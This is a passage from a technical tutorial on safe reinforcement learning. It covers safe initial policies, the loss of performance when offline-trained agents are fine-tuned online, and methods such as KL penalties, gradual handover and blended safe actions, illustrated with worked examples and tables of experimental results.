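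Suppose a robot on a straight track can measure the danger at its current position. The limit is 0.5, and the designer knows that danger changes by at most 0.1 per metre. If the robot measures 0.2 at its starting point, every position within 3 metres must be within the limit. It can drive 3 metres, measure again and extend the known safe region from there. Without a starting point known to be safe, the robot could already be over the limit when it takes its first measurement.

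Measurement error makes the region grow more slowly. If a reading may be wrong by 0.05, the robot has to treat 0.2 as 0.25, and it can add only 2.5 metres. An error in the assumption is more serious. If danger can actually rise by 0.3 per metre, it could be as high as 1.1 at a position 3 metres away that the robot had calculated to be safe.

### A guarantee that does not need a safe start

In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) do not rely on the first premise. Their method computes one direction of change that raises the task return and another that lowers an estimate of future constraint violations. If the two conflict, it removes the part of each that opposes the other and combines what is left.

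The correction matters most when one direction is much longer than the other. For example, if the task direction is ten times as long as the risk direction and the angle between them is 120 degrees, adding them would increase the risk, but the corrected combination lowers it and still improves the task return.

Hao and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and a small enough step, every update made when the objectives' directions conflict improves both objectives. Under a further condition that keeps the risk direction from vanishing while the risk is well above its minimum, the policy also comes close to the lowest reachable risk within a finite number of updates and stays there. But a policy whose risk falls from 0.5 to 0.4 is consistent with these guarantees and may still be far too dangerous to run. The lowest reachable risk may also be more than a designer can accept.

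Hao and colleagues compared methods on four simulated navigation tasks. In the last tenth of training, between 0.3% and 4.9% of their method's episodes violated a constraint, depending on the task, compared with 4.8% to 50.2% for CPO. Part of this difference may arise because CPO is designed to limit *average* cost, and a policy whose average is right at the limit can exceed it in about half of its episodes.

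The comparison also included feasible region iteration, which repeatedly enlarges a learned region of states classified as safe. Its violation rate was 4.8% on one task and 83.6% on another. A learned region can evidently be a poor substitute for one based on a known limit to how fast danger changes.

### Where a safe start comes from

A designer can write the initial policy by hand, as Mestres and colleagues did for a simulated point that had to reach a target among five obstacles. Their initial policy pushes the point away from nearby obstacles, more strongly the closer it gets. The policy is safe but performs the task poorly because it has no information about the target. It also relies on a complete map, because it would not push the point away from an unmapped obstacle.

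Designers who have a full model of the environment can instead compute the policy with the lowest expected cost, as Chow and colleagues did for the grid. This calculation doesn't account for any danger missing from the model.

An initial policy can also come from demonstrations. A policy trained to imitate an expert behaves well in situations the expert encountered, but one small mistake can lead it into a state for which it has no example, where its next action is more likely to be wrong. The expert may also have relied on something the learner cannot observe, such as the wind in the lava worlds.

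A simulator lets the agent make its early mistakes where they do no damage. The resulting policy is safe in the simulator but may not be safe on the real system, which may behave differently. For example, a vehicle that learned to brake on a simulated road with more grip than the real one will brake too late on the real road.

For language models, the usual equivalent is a supervised warm-up, in which the model learns to reproduce example responses before reinforcement learning begins. This makes acceptable responses likely for requests that resemble the examples, but it does not by itself establish that the model stays within a stated cost limit, especially on unfamiliar requests.

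Wherever the initial policy comes from, someone has to check that its cost is within the limit, and checking a strict limit takes many tests. A policy that fails in 10% of episodes has less than a 5% chance of completing 29 episodes without a failure, so a clean run of 29 is reasonable evidence that the failure rate is below 10%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% by the same standard takes about 3,000 episodes without a failure. The evidence covers only the conditions tested, and tests on the real system carry the risk that the safe start was meant to avoid.

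### What happens from an unsafe start

RL-SGF can also recover from an unsafe policy. If the current policy exceeds the limit by a small enough amount, the next policy is safe with high probability, again provided the agent runs enough episodes. The condition becomes harder to meet as the excess grows.

Mestres and colleagues tested recovery on a simulated wheeled robot. They found it hard to construct any safe initial policy for the robot other than standing still, so they started from random parameters, which usually gave an unsafe policy. The table compares this test with the one that used the hand-built safe start. Each figure is an average over five runs, and a return closer to zero is better.

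| Method | Safe policies during training, safe start | Final return, safe start | Safe policies during training, random start | Final return, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted cost, weight starts at 0 | 26.68% | −52.99 | 2.17% | −60.54 |
| Weighted cost, weight starts at 4 | 85.37% | −55.53 | 83.28% | −60.66 |
| CPO | 99.88% | −41.33 | 99.72% | −61.52 |
| RL-SGF | 99.96% | −39.95 | 99.83% | −48.01 |

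A safe initial policy is not enough on its own. In the first row, where the weight on the cost started at zero, almost three-quarters of the policies in the safe-start test exceeded the limit. The columns for the two starts are not directly comparable because the robots moved differently and some settings also changed.

RL-SGF and CPO recovered quickly from the random start, but the percentages make the recovery look safer than it was. With 4,000 updates, 0.17% is about seven unsafe policies per run. The agent ran 200 episodes with each policy, so it spent roughly 1,400 episodes following unsafe ones. This is harmless in a simulation but might destroy a real robot.

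"Safe" also had a weak meaning in these tests. According to the paper, a policy that meets the limit avoids collisions with a probability greater than 1 − 50b when there is no discounting, where b is a number the designer sets. In the safe-start test, b was 0.01, so the guaranteed probability was only above 0.5. In the random-start test, b was 0.05, which makes the bound negative, so it guarantees nothing. The policies may have collided much less often than this, but the table counts them by estimated cost, not by collisions.

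Starting from a random policy can cause far more failures on a harder task. In one experiment in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025), a simulated hand had to turn a pen to a given angle without dropping it. CPO started with a random policy and dropped the pen about 6,700 times during training.

### The price of caution

The main drawback of requiring safety from the beginning is that an agent can satisfy every constraint without ever learning to do its task, because the easiest safe policy to find is often to stand still.

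Some good policies may also be out of reach from a particular start. Suppose a strip of the straight track where the danger is 0.6 separates the robot from a large safe area. The robot can never enter the strip, so it can't use the area beyond it, however valuable that area is. Better measurements would not help, because the only route actually exceeds the limit.

Safe policy iteration can get stuck even when there is no obstacle in the way. For example, suppose a delivery robot passes two junctions on every trip. Each junction has a shortcut that adds 0.10 to the trip's expected cost, and the limit for the whole trip is 0.10. The first shortcut saves one minute and the second saves five, so the best safe policy always takes the second and never the first.

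Suppose the robot starts by taking neither shortcut. With equal slack in every state, each update raises the probability of both shortcuts by the same amount, because both save time. The budget runs out when the robot takes each one half the time, which saves three minutes on average instead of five. To do better, the robot would have to give up the first shortcut before using the second more often. No update makes it do so, because that step alone would lower the task return.

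Chow and colleagues prove that a related version of their method finds the best safe policy, but the proof requires the initial policy to be close to that policy already. In the earlier example, with 0.06 of the budget unused, a cost of at most 1 per step and no episode longer than 20 steps, the two policies' action probabilities can differ by at most 0.000075 in any state. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they report that their algorithms often came close to the best policy without meeting it.

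Whether an agent can fall into this kind of trap depends on the update rule. For an idealised form of C-TRPO with exact values and infinitely small steps, Milosevic and colleagues prove that the policy stays safe and its return converges to the highest that any safe policy can achieve. The proof assumes a policy that can represent every possible behaviour, and it does not cover the practical algorithm, which uses estimated costs.

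Excessive caution can also develop during training, even without a safe initial policy or a cost limit. Mani and colleagues trained a deep Q-learning agent to cross a small island to a goal. Stepping into the water ended the episode with a penalty, and the agent received a reward only at the goal. The map varied among four versions, so the agent couldn't memorise a route.

Early penalties lowered the agent's value estimates for all states, including the safe ones. The agent soon stopped exploring and moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the episode ran out of time. This kept it out of the water, but it did not reliably reach the goal. Mani and colleagues link the result to primacy bias, the tendency of an agent's earliest experiences to keep influencing what it learns later.

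A second agent also received the distance from each cell to the nearest water. It learned low values for cells beside the water and higher values for cells further away. It explored more of the island and found the best policy. The penalty was the same for both agents, so the first agent's problem was that it could not tell which states were dangerous.

Designers rarely have such distances, so Mani and colleagues trained a separate model to predict how many steps remain before the agent reaches an unsafe state. The agent receives this prediction along with its usual observations. On four simulated tasks, including the pen task, the algorithms learned faster and failed less often during training with the prediction than without it. However, the model learns from the agent's failures, so it cannot predict a danger before the first accident.

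## How a good initial policy is lost at the start of training

A good initial policy protects an agent only until further training degrades it, which often happens quickly. An agent that performs well after learning from stored data can get much worse within its first few thousand steps of new experience. Researchers call this "unlearning".

Training of this kind usually has two stages. In offline training, the agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour, such as human demonstrations or logs from an earlier controller, without acting itself. In fine-tuning, it acts, collects new data and continues to learn. The policy already performs well when fine-tuning begins, so the damage must come from the value function that directs the updates or from the change from recorded to newly collected data.

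### A value network that starts from nothing

A policy trained to imitate demonstrations has no value function. Most algorithms need one to improve the policy, so designers often pair a good policy with a randomly initialized value network.

Suppose the agent in the five-cell example starts from the safe policy that moves right with probability 0.8, and a single parameter sets that probability in every cell. The untrained value network from the earlier example gives a step left from cell 2 an estimated advantage of 0.45. With a learning rate of 1, one update on that step lowers the probability of moving right to 0.74. The chance of ending in the hazard rises from 0.06 to 0.11, which puts the policy outside the safe region if the limit is 0.1.

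Yuan, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Decorator*, showed the effect with a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a red cube and place it on a green one. Their initial policy had learned to do this from demonstrations. They then updated it using a random value network. After 100 gradient steps, the arm still grasped the red cube but failed to place it accurately. After 200, it struggled to grasp the cube at all. The evidence is example videos without success rates, so it doesn't establish how often the damage occurs.

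The arm received a reward only for completing the task. Yuan and colleagues point out that a policy that has stopped succeeding gets no more reward to learn from, which makes recovery very hard. Their test with a faucet-turning robot supports this. Fine-tuning over the whole task never produced a success, but the success rate reached 100% when the initial policy carried out the first 120 steps of each episode and the learner controlled only the rest. A random value network evidently does less harm when the agent is close enough to the reward to correct the network quickly.

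One remedy is to train the value network before it can affect the policy. Yuan and colleagues tried two versions of this. The version that trained the network on demonstrations alone gave little benefit, which they attribute to the lack of failed attempts in that data.

Yuan and colleagues also let the agent act while they trained only the value network. Their algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), adds a bonus for varied actions and adjusts the weight of that bonus automatically. During this phase, the weight and the value network's errors grew out of control, probably because SAC raises the weight when actions vary too little, and a policy that is not being trained cannot make its actions more varied. They then held the weight constant until the policy began training, but three of six runs still became unstable afterwards.

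### Values that are too low

Offline reinforcement learning produces a value function, but often a deliberately pessimistic one. The stored data contain no information about untried actions, so a network may overestimate some of them, and the agent cannot try them during offline training to discover the mistake.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) deals with this by adding a penalty to the value network's training loss:

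loss = prediction error + k · [ average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions ]

The penalty, weighted by k, lowers the estimated values of actions the policy would choose and raises those of actions in the data. This discourages the policy from choosing untested actions, but it can also make the estimates much lower than the returns the policy earns.

Suppose the learned policy's action is truly worth 10 but has an estimated value of 2. During fine-tuning, the agent tries a new action with an estimated value of 1 and gets a return of 4. The table uses a learning rate of 0.5, so each trial moves an estimate halfway towards the observed return.

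| Stage | Estimate, learned action | Estimate, new action | Preferred action | Its true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2 | 1 | Learned | 10 |
| After one trial of the new action | 2 | 2.5 | New | 4 |
| After one more trial of the learned action | 6 | 2.5 | Learned | 10 |

The agent's estimate of 2.5 for the new action is still too low. The new action looks better only because the agent underestimates the learned action by even more. One more trial of the learned action would correct the ranking, but an agent that always takes the action with the higher estimate would never make that trial.

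The order of the trials also matters. If the agent had first repeated its learned action, that action's estimated value would have risen to 6, and a return of 4 could not have made the new action look better. In practice, the estimates take longer to correct because most updates rely on the estimate for the next state, which is pessimistic too.

Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, found this pattern in a simulated robot that had to place an object in a container while ignoring a distractor. After offline training with CQL, the robot succeeded about half the time. Its success rate fell when fine-tuning began, then recovered as the value estimates rose to their true range. The timing fits the explanation, but a better test is to change the value estimates and see whether the dip disappears.

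Their method, calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL), makes that change. In the first average of the penalty, it replaces Q(s, a) with

max( Q(s, a), V_data(s) )

where V_data(s) is the expected return from state s under the policy that collected the data. Once an estimate falls below V_data(s), the penalty stops pushing it down.

If the data-collecting policy earned an average of 6 in the example above, the penalty would not push the learned action's estimate below 6, so the new action, with a return of 4, could not overtake it. If the data-collecting policy earned only 3, the new action could still overtake it. Calibration therefore guards against actions worse than the data-collecting policy, but not against every action worse than the learned policy.

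Nakamoto and colleagues tested Cal-QL on 11 simulated tasks, including steering a four-legged robot through mazes and handling objects with a robot hand. The scores below run from 0 to 100. Regret measures how far performance falls short of the best possible, averaged over fine-tuning, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Task | CQL score, before → after | CQL regret | Cal-QL score, before → after | Cal-QL regret |
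|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 55 → 13 | 0.86 | 79 → 99 | 0.11 |
| Kitchen tasks, no complete demonstrations | 56 → 50 | 0.55 | 38 → 80 | 0.27 |
| Placing an object | 50 → 97 | 0.15 | 49 → 99 | 0.11 |
| Medium maze, varied data | 65 → 98 | 0.06 | 75 → 98 | 0.05 |
| Average of all 11 tasks | 42 → 71 | 0.41 | 44 → 90 | 0.22 |

Unlearning may not show in the final scores. In the object-placing task, CQL reached almost the same final score as Cal-QL, even though it had lost and regained its initial skill.

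The benefit of calibration depends on the data. In the medium maze, both methods worked well with varied data. Nakamoto and colleagues then replaced that data with recordings of a scripted controller that always walked from the same start to the same goal. CQL's performance dropped when fine-tuning began and did not recover, while Cal-QL's did not drop. On 15 walking and running tasks, Cal-QL did no better than CQL: its average regret was 0.17, compared with 0.12 for CQL. Calibration should therefore help most when a safe policy comes from a few similar demonstrations, because value estimates are then most likely to be too low.

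Dropping the penalty when fine-tuning began did not solve the problem by itself. Agents that trained with CQL and then switched to SAC, which lacks the penalty, fell from an average score of 42 to 29.

### Data that no longer match

In the Cal-QL experiments, the agent kept training on the stored data alongside its new experience. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) removed the stored data at the start of fine-tuning to find out what it contributed.

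On a simulated kitchen task, the success rates of two offline methods, CQL and IQL, fell to nearly zero and never recovered. Cal-QL's performance also fell, then recovered but hardly improved on its starting level. Zhou and colleagues call the initial drop "unlearning", whether or not the agent recovers. They reserve "forgetting" for damage that further training can barely repair, as happened with CQL and IQL.

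They then varied the share of stored data in Cal-QL's training batches between 0 and 25%. With less stored data, the value network's errors on the stored data grew sharply. Its errors on new data stayed small, so a designer who monitored only the new data would have missed the problem.

Zhou and colleagues trace the collapse to the spread of value errors. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 and, with γ = 0.9, has a correct estimated value of 9. During fine-tuning, the action leads to a slightly different state that is also worth 10 but is missing from the stored data, and the pessimistic network's estimate for it is 2. The update then pulls the action's estimate from 9 towards 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The lower estimate in turn reduces the targets for earlier states. If the algorithm keeps its pessimistic penalty during fine-tuning, the values of untried actions fall further. Zhou and colleagues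 call this a "downward spiral". By the time the estimates recover, the policy may have lost its original behaviour.

Keeping all the stored data prevents the worst of this, but in three environments, Cal-QL with stored data learned substantially more slowly than an agent that used the same data but started with an untrained policy.

### A warm-up with the initial policy

Warm-start reinforcement learning (WSRL), the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, replaces the stored data with a small amount of fresh experience from the initial policy:

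1. It copies both the policy and the value function from offline training.
2. It runs the initial policy for 5,000 steps without updating anything, and stores what happens.
3. It then trains both networks with SAC, which has no pessimistic penalty, on the warm-up data and everything the agent collects afterwards.

In the earlier example, the agent would repeat its learned action before comparing it with new ones. The warm-up data also keep the first updates close to situations the value function was already trained on. In the third stage, WSRL makes four value updates per step and uses ten value networks to limit estimation errors.

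On seven tasks without stored data, WSRL matched or outperformed the other methods. Removing the warm-up made results worse or much more variable in three environments. Zhou and colleagues also tried a warm-up of random actions, which was barely better than no warm-up, so the benefit comes from the initial policy's behavior and not just from having more data. A warm-up of 1,000 steps sometimes led to unstable training, while one of 20,000 steps could slow later improvement.

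The warm-up didn't eliminate unlearning. Zhou and colleagues tested the agent every 2,000 steps during the first 50,000 steps in six environments. Performance still dipped when the updates began, but it recovered much faster than with CQL or Cal-QL. Training only the value function for 10,000 or 30,000 steps before updating the policy didn't prevent the dip, which appeared once the policy started to change.

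They argue that no method without stored data can rule out such a dip in every environment, because if the reward depends on a precise action, even a tiny change in the policy can turn success into failure. Consistent with this, they found that the KL divergence between the initial policy and the WSRL policy, measured in the situations the agent was encountering, stayed small even during the dip. A KL penalty can keep a policy close to its starting point without guaranteeing that it will perform as well.

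Zhou and colleagues also tested WSRL on a real robot arm that had to insert a block with pegs into matching holes. The policy from offline training succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After 11 minutes of warm-up and 7 minutes of learning, it succeeded in all 20. An agent that used the stored data but started with an untrained policy had no successes after 50 minutes. This is strong evidence of fast improvement on one task, but weaker evidence about whether the learning was safe, because a separate control kept the arm inside a fixed area whatever the policy did.

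During the warm-up, the agent runs its initial policy, so it is as safe as that policy. It can become less safe only once the updates begin. WSRL also depends on a useful initial policy. On a task where a robot hand had to move a ball, offline training produced a policy that almost never succeeded, and WSRL failed to learn from it.

### When to preserve the policy and when to preserve the data

WSRL discards the stored data and preserves the policy, while other methods do the reverse. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, propose a way to choose between them. The designer compares the initial policy's average return with the average return in the stored data:

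- If the policy's return is clearly higher, fine-tuning should preserve the policy.
- If the return in the data is clearly higher, fine-tuning should preserve the data.
- If the returns are about equal, preserving either should work about as well.

A learned policy can perform much better or much worse than the recordings it was trained on. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, one set of recordings had an average score of 0.15, but Cal-QL learned a policy from them that scored 1.00. For a robot hand opening a door, every recorded attempt succeeded, but the Cal-QL policy succeeded only 11% of the time, so protecting that policy would mostly preserve failure.

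Li and colleagues tested the rule on 21 combinations of task and data, each with three ways of training the initial policy, and ran each of the 63 cases ten times. To preserve the policy, they used either a 5,000-step warm-up or continued pessimistic training. To preserve the data, they took half of every training batch from the stored record, either keeping the trained networks or resetting them to random values. They then compared the better policy-preserving method with the better data-preserving one.

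| Return before fine-tuning | Preserving the policy worked better | No significant difference | Preserving the data worked better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy clearly higher (32 cases) | 24 | 6 | 2 |
| About equal (8 cases) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Data clearly higher (23 cases) | 1 | 3 | 19 |

The predictions were right in 45 of the 63 cases, or 71%. Always choosing to preserve the policy would have been right in 27 cases. In three cases the result was the opposite of the prediction. The other 15 errors were smaller, such as a tie where the rule had predicted a winner.

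The rule did worst when the returns were about equal, with only two correct predictions out of eight. Li and colleagues note that the differences in these cases were usually small, less than 0.1 in six of the eight. These cases also provide little evidence about how to protect a good policy, because in seven of them both the policy and the data scored below 0.13.

The count also depends on how large a gap the designer treats as meaningful. Li and colleagues used a margin of 0.05 on a scale where 1 is roughly expert performance. With a margin of 0.1, the rule classified more cases as equal and was right in only 37 of the 63.

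In 13 of the 23 cases where the data were clearly better than the policy, resetting the networks gave better results than keeping them. An initial policy can therefore be bad enough to hinder learning. A designer concerned about safety still has reason to hesitate before resetting it, because a reset could replace a poor but harmless policy with a random one that does harm.

Li and colleagues also measured how far performance fell. The next table covers the 32 cases where the policy was clearly better than the data. The drop is from the initial policy's score to the lowest later score, and the gain is from the initial score to the best one.

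| Fine-tuning method | Average drop in the first 50,000 steps | Average gain by 50,000 steps | Average gain by 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Warm-up | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Pessimistic training | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Stored data | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Stored data, networks reset | 0.62 | −0.03 | 0.40 |
| Stored data and pessimistic training | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

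The warm-up had the largest final gain but reduced the early drop only slightly. Combining stored data with pessimistic training nearly eliminated the drop but had the smallest final gain. The results varied widely between cases, so small differences in the table mean little. But the difference between a drop of 0.33 and one of 0.07 is large enough to matter to a designer who must avoid a bad start, and who might reasonably reject the warm-up despite its larger final gain.

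### What would show a loss of safety

These experiments measure task return or success, and either can fall without the agent violating a constraint. In the five-cell environment, an agent that starts pacing between cells 2 and 3 loses all its task return but never touches the hazard. A robot arm that can no longer grasp a cube may also do no damage.

A policy can also become less safe while its return rises. The delivery robot described earlier could save time by taking a shortcut that added to its expected cost. If it learned to take that shortcut more often during fine-tuning, its return would improve even as its expected cost went over the limit. A language model could similarly become more helpful on ordinary requests while losing its tendency to refuse harmful ones.

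To show that unlearning has made an agent unsafe, an experiment needs a cost and a limit that are separate from the task reward. The experimenters must first establish that the initial policy meets the limit, then record the cost of every training episode, including those in which the agent explores.

Separate test episodes are a poor substitute because a short test can easily miss a rare failure. Yuan and colleagues, for example, tested their agents on 50 episodes after every 50,000 steps of training. The success rate also changes little when rare failures become more common. If serious accidents rose from 0.1% to 1% of episodes and every other episode succeeded, the success rate would fall only from 99.9% to 99%, which would be hard to see on a graph of returns.

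The experiment also needs a comparison group that runs the initial policy without updates. If the unchanged policy has 10 accidents in 10,000 episodes and the learning agent has 40, further training probably accounts for about 30 of them. Without that comparison, experimenters could not separate the harm caused by unlearning from the risk already present in the initial policy.

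## Ways to keep the agent close to its safe initial policy

If further training can ruin a safe initial policy, designers can try to keep the agent close to it. They can penalize the agent for moving away, rule out actions that the initial policy never takes, or have a safe controller share control while the agent learns. The protection depends on how they measure closeness and how safe the reference policy is.

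### Small steps that add up

TRPO limits the size of each update but not the total drift from the initial policy. Suppose the agent in the five cells picks a direction once, in cell 2, and keeps to it. Under its initial policy, it goes left, into the hazard, 1% of the time. With a KL limit of 0.01 per update, the probability of going left can rise to 3.1% after one update, 6.2% after two and 10.2% after three. If the cost limit is 0.1, the third update takes the policy outside the safe region, even though every update stayed within the trust region.

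If the same limit of 0.01 applied to the KL divergence from the *initial* policy, the agent could reach at most 3.1%, however long it trained.

### What a KL penalty does to the policy

Instead of a strict limit, many methods subtract a penalty from the return. For a single decision, the agent then maximises

Σ π(a) · Q(a) − τ · Σ π(a) · log [ π(a) / π₀(a) ]

where π₀ is the reference policy and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the KL divergence of the new policy from the reference. The two policies have swapped places compared with the TRPO formula, so the divergence is now infinite if the *new* policy takes an action that the reference never takes.

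At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another must bring no gain. The rate at which the objective changes with π(a) is Q(a) − τ · log[π(a)/π₀(a)] − τ, so this quantity must be the same for every action the policy takes. Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = π₀(a) · exp(Q(a)/τ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With two actions, the penalised optimum multiplies the initial odds of going left by exp[(Q(left) − Q(right))/τ].

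In the novelty example with β = 1, the agent's next trip was worth 1.9 if it went left and 1.28 if it went right. This difference of 0.62 multiplies the odds of going left by about 22 at τ = 0.2, but only by 1.9 at τ = 1.

| KL weight τ | Goes left, if π₀ never does | Goes left, if π₀ does 1% of the time | Goes left, if π₀ flips a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 18% | 96% |
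| 1 | 0% | 1.8% | 65% |
| 5 | 0% | 1.1% | 53% |

The safe start makes a large difference at τ = 0.2, but 18% is still above a cost limit of 0.1. Staying within that limit requires a τ of at least 0.26. This minimum is proportional to the gap between the two values, which designers rarely know before training, so τ is as hard to choose in advance as β.

The penalty also limits improvement. Suppose the initial policy goes right 80% of the time and the agent receives only the task reward, so that going right is worth 0.9 and going left is worth 0. With τ = 1, the best penalised policy goes right 91% of the time. The agent will keep entering the hazard on 9% of trips however long it trains, because the penalty preserves the initial policy's unsafe behaviour as well as its safe behaviour.

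In a longer task, the penalty applies in every state and changes the value function as well. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, show that the maximum over next actions in the Q-learning target then becomes

τ · log Σ π₀(a′ | s′) · exp(Q(s′, a′)/τ)

For the choice in cell 2, with a 1% chance of left and τ = 0.2, this comes to 1.32, compared with an ordinary maximum of 1.9. A tempting action therefore adds little to the value of the states that lead to it if the reference policy rarely takes it.

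### Actions the initial policy never takes

The column of zeros in the table gives a different kind of guarantee from the other two. When the initial probability of going left is 1%, the penalty for going left is finite, and a large enough reward will outweigh it. An initial probability of zero makes the penalty infinite, so neither a larger bonus nor a smaller τ can change the result.

This protects only against actions that are entirely absent from the reference. *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (Wang, White and White, 2025) gives the target policy of the offline method InAC, which is proportional to exp(Q(a)/τ) for every action that the data-collecting policy takes and zero for every other action. The target therefore never goes left if the data-collecting policy never does. But if that policy goes left just 1% of the time, the target at τ = 0.2 goes left 96% of the time,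 the same as if that policy had gone left half the time.

Lim and colleagues protect training by collecting all the data with a fixed policy that gives zero probability to any action known to lead out of the safe region. This policy doesn't have to be good at the task, but it has to vary its actions enough to explore. The agent learns its value function from this data with the KL-penalised target above, and the algorithm computes a new policy from the values only after that learning is finished. Updates can't make data collection more dangerous because they don't change the policy that collects the data.

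They tested this on FrozenLake, a grid of 16 cells in which the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. The data-collecting policy gave zero probability to moves into holes. Both their method and ordinary Q-learning found better policies than the data-collecting one, but their method learned faster and its results varied less across five runs. An agent can evidently improve on a safe policy without trying anything unsafe, at least where someone can mark every dangerous move beforehand.

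The guarantee is weaker for the trained policy. To keep the divergence finite, the learning target uses a smoothed reference that gives every action a small probability, including moves into holes. The final policy therefore gives those moves a small probability too. Their values also stay at the initial zero because the agent never tries them. This is harmless in FrozenLake, where no outcome is worth less than zero. But if every step gave a reward of -1, an untried move into a hole would have a higher value than a long path to the goal. Only the move's low probability in the reference would then limit how often the policy chose it.

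On the second task, balancing a pole on a cart, Lim and colleagues counted a tilt of more than 9 degrees as unsafe. The largest tilt under their method was usually smaller than under other methods with similar returns. When the agent had to choose continuous forces and the reference was a network trained on stored data, the method became too cautious and performed poorly. They attribute this to errors in the estimated reference.

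Forbidding an action does not rule out its consequences if a permitted action can also cause them. For example, a robot that never steers towards a ledge may still slide over it.

### Handing over control gradually

A designer can also leave the safe policy unchanged and let the learner take over a growing part of each episode. In jump-start reinforcement learning, which Uchendu and colleagues introduced in 2023, a fixed guide policy acts for the first h steps and an exploration policy acts for the rest. At first the exploration policy controls only the last step. The algorithm reduces h when the average return of recent episodes matches the best so far to within a tolerance.

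In the five-cell example, suppose the guide always moves right and the learner chooses each move by flipping a fair coin. A learner that starts in cell 2 is two cells from both the hazard and the goal, so it has a 50% chance of ending in the hazard. If the guide makes the first move, the learner takes over in cell 3, three cells from the hazard and one from the goal, and the chance falls to 25%. The guide also brings the learner closer to the reward, which helps the learner correct its value estimates. The faucet-turning robot in the previous section learned successfully under a similar arrangement.

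Wang and colleagues explain the order by noting that a bad move near the start of an episode can lead the agent into unfamiliar states for the rest of it, whereas a bad move near the end has little time to do damage. This argument is sensible for returns but less reassuring about safety, because a single bad move at the end can still drop a glass or hit a wall.

They found that the method is sensitive to the tolerance. With a large tolerance, control passes quickly, which suits a mediocre initial policy but can ruin a nearly optimal one. To find the right setting, a designer would have to try several on the real system. In their example of heating a hospital, a trial with the wrong setting would make the patients uncomfortable.

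Their variant, Automatic Jump Start, removes the tolerance. A separate value network estimates how well the combined policy would perform for a given h, and the learner gets more steps when this estimate at least matches the one for the initial policy. The estimate varies less than an average over five recent episodes. The guide also keeps learning, using the cautious InAC updates.

Wang and colleagues tested this on three simulated walking and running robots with initial policies of three quality levels, running each combination 15 times. On average, the worst return during fine-tuning was only slightly lower than with InAC alone, and the final improvement was about as large as with SAC. SAC's return dropped much further early in fine-tuning. On HalfCheetah, the learner's share of the episode grew quickly when the initial policy was mediocre, but settled below 100 of the 1,000 steps when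 the initial policy was nearly optimal.

The paper also tested PROTO, which uses a KL penalty to restrain the policy during fine-tuning. Several methods, including PROTO, lost performance in at least one of two environments when they started from a nearly optimal policy. The experiments all measured returns and had no separate cost limit, so they do not show that gradual handover reduces violations.

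### Blending the safe and the learned action

Jump-start divides the episode by time, so it hands over control at the same step whether the agent is in danger or not. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, divide control according to risk. Their method, AutoSafe, mixes two actions at every step:

action = (1 − κ) · learned action + κ · safe action

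This works for continuous actions such as forces, where a point between two valid actions is usually valid too. The blending weight κ depends on a safety margin m, which is 1 well inside the safe region and 0 at its boundary:

κ = (exp[p(1 − m)] − 1) / (exp(p) − 1)

The sharpness p determines how early the safe controller begins to intervene. Halfway to the boundary, at m = 0.5, κ is 0.38 if p is 1 and 0.08 if p is 5. At the boundary κ is always 1, so the safe controller has full control. Blending also makes exploration less random, because it multiplies the variance of the learned action by (1 − κ)². The agent therefore explores least near the boundary, where a random action could do the most harm.

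The usual alternative is a hard filter, which replaces the learned action when the margin becomes too small. The executed action no longer depends on the learned policy, so the agent learns little about how to avoid the next intervention. Cao and colleagues showed this with an agent trained to balance a pole 10 or 20 centimetres from the safe controller's target position. With a hard filter, interventions became rarer until about 20,000 steps and then levelled off, while the value network's errors rose sharply. With blending, the agent kept relying less on the safe controller.

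Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe with seven other methods on four simulated tasks. The next table gives averages over five runs for four of the methods. AdaLam also blends safe and learned actions, but tunes the blending weight only for performance.

| Task | SAC alone: return / violations | Hard filter: return / violations | AdaLam: return / violations | AutoSafe: return / violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
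| Cart-pole | 479 / 74 | 385 / 0 | 474 / 40 | 478 / 0 |
| Glucose control | −155 / 24 | −124 / 0 | −384 / 0 | −131 / 0 |
| Quadrotor | 0.6 / 2,437 | 18 / 50 | 89 / 47,150 | 741 / 0 |
| Four-legged robot | 602 / 1,896 | 1,881 / 0.2 | 477 / 961 | 2,015 / 0 |

AutoSafe had no violations on any task. Its advantage over the hard filter was large only for the quadrotor. On the four-legged robot, the difference in return was small compared with the variation between runs, and on glucose control the hard filter did slightly better. Blending is not safe in itself. As AdaLam's weight on the safe action fell, its violations rose sharply and it learned little more.

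The sharpness p also has to suit the task. AutoSafe learns it along with the policy, and the learned values differed substantially between tasks. Cao and colleagues report that hand-set schedules need tuning for each task and can bias the design, as they found with the quadrotor.

To avoid violations, the method relies on a safe controller and a margin that the designers computed beforehand from a model of the system. If the model is wrong, κ may reach 1 too late or bring in an action that does not help. The method worked in three runs on a real cart-pole, where the blending weight fell as performance improved, but engineers can model a cart-pole accurately.

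### A recovery policy and a growing region

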